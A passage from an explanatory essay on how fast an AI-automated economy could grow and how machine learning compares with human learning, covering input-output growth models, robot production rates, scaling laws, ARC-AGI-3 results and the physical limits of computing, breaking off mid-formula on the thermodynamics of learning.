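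He gets the second figure from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, divides the 2017 US economy into 398 sectors and adds two more, for robots and computing. For each sector, it calculates the inputs, equipment and replacement parts needed per dollar of output. It then looks for the mix of sectors in which everything can grow at the same rate with nothing left over. Von Neumann showed how to find the fastest such rate in separate work on economics. With a single sector, the calculation reduces to the formula above with everything reinvested.

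At the hours factories currently work, Binder's economy doubles in 1.2 years before allowing for depletion or construction delays, close to the simple formula's 1.5 years. With those allowances, it doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency, and in nine months if they run continuously. If people consume part of the output, the range rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. *Part 1* lists several similar earlier estimates that also assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar, whose 2025 work popularised the term "industrial explosion".

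In Binder's technical results, a tenfold increase in the price of a robot body and in the computing needed per worker lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to just over two at current working hours, though he writes that even tenfold higher costs for robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. The computing requirement is very uncertain because it comes from an estimate of the brain's processing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

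These rates describe an economy already rebuilt for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than any country has now. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition, using energy output as the best single measure of size. With half of output saved and an average construction delay of six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. After ten years the economy would be perhaps 11 to 16 times its original size, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every year from the start.

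### Mining, energy and construction

Mining is a weak limit on growth. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now, and an economy ten times as large would have to use still poorer ore. *Part 1* estimates that over the first several doublings the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead or zinc would rise two- or threefold. But mining is only about 1% of output, so this lowers annual growth by roughly 0.02. Oil is a stronger limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves.

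Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one, because power plants take a lot of capital to build. A solar farm needs around 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything that goes into making it. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on such farms couldn't double in less than about 1.1 years. Lighter, shorter-lived panels could lower that limit a great deal, but nobody makes them at scale yet.

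Construction time has an effect that people tend to underestimate at high growth rates. While a power plant stands half-built, the rest of the economy keeps growing, so the materials tied up in it cost more and more in lost growth. If capital waits L years on average before it becomes useful, the growth rate falls from g₀ to the value of g that satisfies

g e^(gL) = g₀.

The average wait is about half the building time, because builders commit the materials gradually. The first row below is the 3.5-year example, and the second is Binder's economy at the emergency pace, before depletion and delays.

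| Doubling time with no wait | With a one-year wait | With a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |

A two-year wait adds a third to the slow economy's doubling time and more than doubles the fast one's, so any forecast of very rapid growth depends heavily on how quickly robots could build things. *Part 1* assumes that round-the-clock robot crews could put up structures in three to six months. Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days to build, is a precedent for the upper end of that range, though most factories take one to two years.

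Chip plants take much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Getting a grid connection can take as long, and large power stations and data centres in the United States often wait several years for one.

In the discussion below *Part 1*, one reader argued that producing the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck for the whole economy, because it is not clear that more spending can speed up such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more plants in advance. But he acknowledged that the bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors.

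The reader's worry seems stronger for the first few doublings. An input-output table in dollars effectively assumes closure, because it treats a sector as a recipe that anyone can scale up. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. These machines cost little compared with the world's output, yet they could play the same role as the missing 4 tons in the factory example. Binder's reply is more convincing over a longer period, or with older types of chip.

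### How fast robot production is growing

Robots are the one part of this economy with good recent data. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and the doubling time of annual output since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
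| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The doubling time of humanoid robots deserves the least attention, though it gets the most, because it is measured from a base of almost zero and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. Robotic arms, which do a great deal of manufacturing, have the longest doubling time.

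Demand for robots would rise sharply if they could do most manual jobs, so Denain and Rivière use wartime production as a comparison. During the Second World War, US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold. From cases like these, they infer that four-legged robots could reach doubling times of 5 to 8 months, and robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones 10 to 16 months. Wartime industries grew this fast by taking workers, buildings and metal from the rest of the economy, which an economy as a whole can't do.

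New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest component is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so current production would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. If demand began to surge at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people run the factories throughout. Robots that helped build robots would shorten the later stages.

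All of the fast estimates assume that machines can do physical work, which may become possible long after they can do office work. Things any toddler can do, such as picking up objects, are often harder to automate than things people consider intellectually difficult, which is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example economy in which cognitive work is fully automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap follows from numbers chosen for illustration and isn't a forecast, but it shows that automating cognitive work needn't start the industrial doubling.

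Binder expects a short gap. People have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s, so he argues that what robots lack is a competent controller, which a sufficiently capable AI would provide. He adds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, as workers moved into the remaining jobs. This argument is good if most people can do the remaining tasks, but weaker if those tasks require rare skills or have to happen in a fixed order.

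If the example fleet's hardware grew at the industrial rate, doubling every 3.5 years, its 6,250 instances would become about 7,600 in a year, roughly half as many as at the recent growth rate of AI computing power. AI hardware can grow faster than industry because chips keep improving and because it is taking a rising share of industrial output. That share cannot rise indefinitely. If it started at 2% of an economy's output and doubled every year, it would reach 100% in less than six years. The chip trend can be used for forecasts of the next few years, but longer forecasts have to switch to the industrial rate well before the share reaches that limit.

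## How to compare machine and human learning speed

More chips and factories let us run more copies of a model, but each copy starts with only what the original learned. Learning speed is a separate question, and it can be measured by the number of examples needed, the hours taken, or how much a whole population comes to know. A language model needs vastly more text than a child but gets through it much faster, and it can merge what its copies learn, which people can't do. Many disagreements about learning speed come from treating one of these measures as the only one.

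### Learning per example

By early adolescence a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words, or 133 million tokens. That is about 23,000 words a day for twelve years, and many children get far fewer. Developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 110,000 times as much language as the child.

But the child ends up speaking one or two languages, while the model has also learned law, organic chemistry and programming, which a child couldn't learn just by listening to parents. A fairer comparison trains a model on as many words as a child hears and tests how much language it learns.

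The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, is a community effort to train good models on a developmentally realistic number of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that entrants can train on the text up to ten times and use as much compute as they like. A model in the main track can therefore process a billion words, ten times what a child hears. The text also differs from what children hear. Only 39% of it in the challenge's first year was the sort of language children encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and much of the rest came from sources like Wikipedia.

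Within those rules, small models learn grammar surprisingly well. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round, reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In 2025 the best system for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and the rule for choosing which words to hide changed during training. For the fourth round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). A model that scores well on these tests still falls far short of conversing like a twelve-year-old, so the challenge has narrowed the gap for grammar much more than for everything else children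 do with language.

Language is also a small part of what a child takes in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses receive a billion bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old has received about 7,200 terabytes while awake, 120 times as much as the roughly 60 terabytes in 15 trillion tokens of text. But children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so most of that data can't be necessary for language, and 100 million words is the better figure for comparing how people and models learn to use words.

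### Why more data helps less and less

Learning theory offers a way to calculate how many examples are enough. Suppose the learner has to find one rule among |H| possible rules, and one of them fits perfectly. If it picks any rule that agrees with m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples will be below ε, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Theorists call this a sample-complexity bound. If specifying the rule takes 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules and ln|H| is 693. To be 99% confident that its error rate is below 1%, the learner needs (693 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 70,000 examples. Getting the error below 0.5% takes 140,000. When the examples are noisy or no rule fits perfectly, the corresponding formula squares ε, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples.

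This formula's result means very little for a whole language model, because it gives the number of examples that is enough in the worst case, and real text is very different from the worst case. The example system's weights contain 8 trillion bits, so the formula gives about 550 trillion examples for a 1% error rate. That is 37 times the number of tokens in the training set, but models generalise well from much less.

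For language models, measurements are more useful. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next). The 1.69 is unpredictability that no amount of training removes. Researchers call such a fit a scaling law. Its last term is the part of the loss that comes from having limited data.

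| Training text | Comparable to | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million tokens | A childhood's worth of language | 2.18 |
| 1.5 billion | A career spent reading | 1.11 |
| 15 trillion | A large model's training set | 0.084 |
| 30 trillion | Twice that | 0.069 |

Halving this term takes about twelve times as much text. A later refit by researchers at Epoch AI gave a larger exponent, 0.37, which reduces that to about seven times. Even if a developer can find a second 15 trillion tokens, they reduce the loss very little compared with the first 15 trillion. The top row is the least reliable, because the fit used much larger training sets and assumed a single pass through the text. A small fall in loss can matter more than it appears to, because the tokens a model still gets wrong may be the ones that depend on difficult reasoning.

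### Evolution as training

People often object that the comparison with children is unfair because evolution trained the human brain in advance. On this view, a child's 100 million words are only the last stage of a training run that took hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers.

If evolution supplied only inherited expectations that correctly narrowed the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules to 2²⁰, the learner would need about 1,850 examples instead of 70,000, according to the formula for sample complexity.

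The size of the human genome limits how much evolution could have built into the brain. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits. The example system's weights hold 1,300 times as many, and the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome could have encoded a layout, a learning method and a set of expectations about objects, faces and speech, but it is too small to specify the strength of each connection. Calculus and programming are also too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them from a few textbooks and some practice.

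Models get a head start too. Their designers choose the architecture and learning method after years of trial and error, which is roughly what evolution did for the brain, and evolved brains produced the training text. So the objection explains part of why children need so few examples, but it doesn't account for the whole gap. For forecasting, it is more useful to measure how quickly each learner picks up something new after its head start, regardless of where that head start came from.

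### A test with unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games designed not to resemble existing ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of up to five keys, pressing an undo button or clicking on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

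The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is the human baseline. This is the form in the official scoring software, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it; the foundation's paper prints the square outside the bracket. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more.

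The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an individual solves fewer. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished it. Most attempts lasted under ten minutes. To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and uses the middle person's count (the third of five, or the third of four). People who got stuck don't affect the baseline, which represents competent play by someone who has understood the game.

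Scores rose very quickly during 2026.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure uses scoring rules revised in April. Under the original rules, the best score was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under either scoring, the models finished hardly any levels. The foundation stopped a run after five times the human number of actions, and even a level completed right at that limit would have scored 4%.

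The September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also gives a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. R&D World reports that in a run with the second type of harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels it finished and needed about half as many moves on average.

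GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored higher with similar settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July OpenAI showed the model could reach 38.3%. That is about five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the gain a tripling, so its comparison presumably started from about 13%. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. This seems right, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, and nobody would take that as a measure of how fast people learn. But 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, because they are all tested under the same conditions.

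It is less clear how much of the rise comes from faster learning. ARC-AGI-3's format became public before Anthropic finished Opus 5, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this possibility using Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results fit training on the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The foundation suspects that models were also trained on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for them in its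 reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

The result has some value even if the model practised on similar games, because the human testers had presumably played video games too. But a model that has practised on thousands of similar games may need very few actions in a new puzzle game and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

Researchers also disagree about what held the early models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance. The foundation had ruled out perception in its paper because Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harness let the model run code on past frames, which could have helped it see as well as plan.

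OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results on professional work such as spreadsheets and legal assignments. ARC-AGI-3 could hardly measure further progress anyway, because one score is already 99.9%.

Only actions count in this test, so it measures learning per interaction. A model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

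### Learning per hour

A person reading 238 words a minute without a break would take about 90,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens (or 85,000 years at the more commonly assumed 250 words a minute). A developer can train a model on that much text in about three months, which is 360,000 times as fast.

Most of that speed comes from using many chips at once. If the run used 4,000 chips, as Mistral's did, it took 1,000 chip-years, and each chip processed text at 90 times the human reading rate. If a bigger model needed 100,000 chips to process the same amount of text in the same three months, each chip's rate would be only 3.6 times the human one. The relevant figure is 360,000 for estimating how soon the model will be ready, and 3.6 for estimating how much hardware it takes to match a human reader.

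Reading speed also overstates learning speed, because the model learns less from each word than a child does. The training run processes 1.9 million tokens a second, so it gets through a childhood's worth of language in 70 seconds. A model that learned as much from each word as a child does might need little more than 70 seconds of training. Real models need 110,000 times as much text, which is why the run takes three months. That is still 48 times as fast as the child, who takes twelve years, and the model learns a great deal besides language.

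A machine that needs far more examples than a person can still learn faster when examples are easy to generate. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days and became stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many, but the program's inefficiency hardly matters because a computer can generate games so easily.

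A machine that needs more examples than a person is at a disadvantage when each example takes a long time to obtain. Suppose a person can learn a laboratory technique from 20 experiments and a machine needs 2,000, and each experiment takes a day. Working on one experiment at a time, the person finishes in three weeks and the machine in five and a half years, however fast its chips are. With a hundred laboratories, the machine could also finish in three weeks, at a hundred times the expense. Any estimate of how fast machines could learn a new field should therefore start with how long one example takes and how many can run side by side.

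### Pooling what the copies learn

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that the largest advantage of digital systems is that they can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights (Hinton, 2023, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*). He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

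The arithmetic is simple. All K copies start with the same weights w. Each one works out from its own examples how the weights should change, giving g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_K, and every copy then applies the average:

w_new = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K,

where η sets the size of the step. The result is exactly what a single model would have computed if it had looked at all the examples itself. Every copy benefits from data that it never saw. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a change that helps one would be meaningless in another.

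The method depends on the copies staying alike, because if they train separately for a long time, their weights drift apart and the average can be worse than any of them. Researchers have, however, found ways to let copies run for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Adding copies also has diminishing returns. Averaging over more examples gives a less noisy estimate of the best change, but once the noise is small, further copies barely improve each step.

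Developers already train large models this way, so it is easy to count the same advantage twice. The three-month run is fast because thousands of chips process different text and average the results. The estimate that machines read 360,000 times as fast as a person already includes this parallelism, and multiplying it by the number of copies that pool their learning would count the parallelism again.

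Hinton often compares the amounts of information exchanged. In an interview that CEOInterviews excerpts as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits. Copying the example system's 8 trillion bits takes 80 seconds over a fast link, while conveying that many bits by talking would take 6,500 years.

Counting raw bits greatly exaggerates the machines' advantage. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 loses little, so half of the 8 trillion bits carry almost no useful information. The copies' changes also overlap heavily, because ten thousand copies reading ordinary English all learn the same grammar. For speech, counting bits understates how much the listener learns. A colleague who says that the pump fails in cold weather transmits very few bits but saves a week of experiments, because the listener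 already understands pumps.

Bandwidth isn't what slows human learning, either. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English amounts to 12.5 million bits, which would take 89 hours to speak at 39 bits a second. Children take years to learn it because they have to work it out from examples. People can also learn from writing, so one person can teach a million others with a textbook, but each of them still has to read it.

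Hinton also thinks that models may have a better learning method than the brain. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he points out that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots hold far more knowledge. They do hold more facts, but they also train on far more text per connection. The example system would see 15 tokens for every parameter, while a person who read for a whole career would see 0.000015 for every connection. A model therefore has to fit a lot of experience into relatively few connections, while a brain has to learn from very little experience with connections to spare. The chatbots' wider knowledge is what one would expect from a million times as much text per connection, so it is weak evidence that their method would also learn better from a child's data.

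### Learning after release

Hinton's argument applies to training. Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, and the instances that customers use don't share what they learn, so if one spends a day learning how a company's accounts work, the others don't gain that knowledge. Researchers call the ability to keep learning on the job continual learning, and at the end of 2026 the usual methods still work around the lack of this ability.

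The main way for a model to learn something without further training is to keep the new information in its context, the text in front of it. Models can pick up a new rule from a few examples this way, and their performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows how well the best ones now do it. But the context is small. A person could read 128,000 tokens in less than seven hours and a million in about 52 hours, and a new employee takes in more than a million tokens' worth of information within two weeks.

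To go further, the software around the model has to summarise old material, or the model has to write notes and look them up later. The same model has scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which indicates how much depends on doing this well. Instances can pool some of what they learn because notes are easy to copy, but this is closer to people sharing documents than to averaging weights. Two sets of notes take up twice as much room as one, and each instance has to read them.

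Developers can also change the weights after release, as Mistral did with three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it updates its autocomplete model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accept. This works because the task is narrow and millions of users give clear feedback.

A model can even train during a task, an approach called test-time training. So far, small systems have used it on small puzzles. It raised the best score in the 2024 competition on the foundation's first test, ARC-AGI-1, to 53.5%. The winners of the 2025 competition used it with a model of only 4 billion parameters and reached 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

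Doing the same for a large general-purpose model is harder. Training on new material tends to damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that changes every day also needs safety testing every day, and what it learns from one customer's files could leak to another customer.

Personal weights would also be expensive. The example system can serve up to 1,000 tasks at once on 16 chips because the tasks all share one set of weights. If every customer had a separate version, each would need 16 chips, and the fleet could serve 6,250 customers instead of several million. Developers can avoid most of this cost by training a small add-on for each customer and leaving the main weights unchanged, though an add-on can store much less than the full model.

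## How to calculate the physical ceiling on computing and learning

Better hardware would speed up both copying and learning, but physics limits how much hardware can improve. The known limits differ by dozens of orders of magnitude because they rest on very different assumptions, so a limit is useful only if you know the assumptions behind it.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

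E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a paper on communication networks, notes that experiments have confirmed it.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference between 0 and 1 must remain somewhere outside the bit. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it adds heat.

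An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's limit. One operation erases many bits, so this doesn't mean chips could become 240 million times more efficient. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, so the gate has erased information.

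In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count about 300 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. A 16-bit multiplier needs around 16 times as many, and a real chip adds a lot of control circuitry. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each operation it completes per clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in a cycle, which is typical, one operation involves about 15,000 switches at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each. Each switch uses about 16,000 times Landauer's limit, which is within the range of 10³ to 10⁶ given in *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

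*Photons = Tokens* also puts current AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times below the thermodynamic limit per token. Much of that gap comes from the roughly 10¹² operations the paper assumes for each token. Nobody knows how to produce a token without those operations, so the per-token gap is a poor guide to how far hardware can improve.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer showed that reversible operations, such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, needn't dissipate any, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can consist entirely of reversible operations. A reversible computer would have to run slowly to avoid giving off heat, and nobody makes one that competes with ordinary chips.

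Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip to room temperature, so the total energy stays the same.

### Quantum mechanics and the speed of light

The Margolus-Levitin limit caps how fast a system can compute. A system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant, so it can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise this maximum, because each one runs proportionally slower.

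Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, though his figure is within a factor of four of Lloyd's.

Lloyd's figure assumes that all of the computer's mass is available as energy for logic, under perfect control. In a real computer, nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of its particles and can't be used. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of clocks, which lowers the ceiling to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. For a computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, the same paper gives a maximum of 10⁴⁰. Requiring the computer to be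 made of ordinary atoms therefore makes the ceiling about 50 billion times lower than Lloyd's.

The speed of light limits how fast the parts of a computer can communicate. In one cycle of the H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock, light travels 16 centimetres. In Lloyd's computer, each bit could change about 18 billion times before a signal arrived from ten centimetres away, so the machine would suit only problems that split into nearly independent parts. In the example system, the delay between chips is negligible. If an instance's 16 chips sit within two metres of one another, light travels between any two of them in at most 7 nanoseconds, while writing a token takes at least 19 milliseconds. Delays matter more when thousands of chips must exchange results at every step of a training run.

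### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimate a more practical ceiling, for chips made with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon transistors. They add the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

E = QN + CLNV².

| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
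| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, capacitance of wire per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

The middle values (geometric means of each range) give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for the transistors and the same for the wires, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges. Their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and largely determines the total.

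These are 4-bit operations. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times the energy, so the ceiling for those is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, around 200 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. (The paper prints 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for Landauer's limit, which is kT without the ln 2, but the range for Q is so wide that this hardly matters.)

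According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), efficiency doubles about every two years. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes 16 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, with a range of 2033 to 2043.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum energy for reliable logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. Below that, thermal noise would cause too many errors. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues for a minimum of 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, only seven times better than an H100. But the minimum implied by Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a 16-bit operation, and they list about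 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules as what the arithmetic already uses. The 10⁻¹³ figure therefore looks more like a description of current chips than a limit.

The 200-fold estimate has a different weakness: it covers arithmetic but mostly ignores memory. If every chip in the example fleet draws its full 700 watts, the fleet uses 0.9 to 14 joules per token, depending on how much text each task keeps in memory. That is 9 to 140 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) per operation, compared with 0.7 at the chip's peak. *Predictive first-principles simulations* gives a similar range of 10 to 100 for whole systems. Engineers could therefore save a lot of energy with existing transistors by moving data less.

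Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible, optical and analogue computing, as well as chips that calculate inside their memory. Any of these could exceed the ceiling. One probabilistic design built entirely from transistors is projected to match a GPU on an image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. However, a projection for one image benchmark is weak evidence about language models.

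### Comparing chips with the brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare its efficiency with a chip's, we also need to know how much computation it does, and estimates of that differ enormously.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts but stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

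The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ comes from estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith gives less weight to a second method, which starts with a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third method uses Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if the brain erases at least one bit for each operation's worth of work, it can't do the work of more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher. He also mentions estimates based on the brain's communication bandwidth, but he doesn't vet them.

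If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, 35 times as many as an H100. At 10¹⁷ it would be 3,500 times as efficient, while at 10¹³ the H100 would be nearly three times as efficient. So the common claim that brains are far more efficient than chips depends on where in Carlsmith's range the true figure lies. It also depends on what is counted, because the 700 watts leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, and the 20 watts leaves out the body. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons mean little unless they state these boundaries.

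Carlsmith's figure can also be used to check the number of human-speed workers in the example fleet. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per brain, 100,000 H100s match 100,000 brains, but counting tokens gives 1 to 16 million workers. A worker who handles 5 tokens a second uses only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, 1/2,000 of Carlsmith's figure. Either the model does much less than a brain does, or 10¹⁵ is far more than the work requires, or probably some of both. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough, which can be much more than the minimum.

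### The energy cost of learning

Learning has a thermodynamic limit of its own. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a single artificial neuron that learns to give the correct yes-or-no label to each of a set of patterns. They proved that

I ≤ ΔS + Q/kT,

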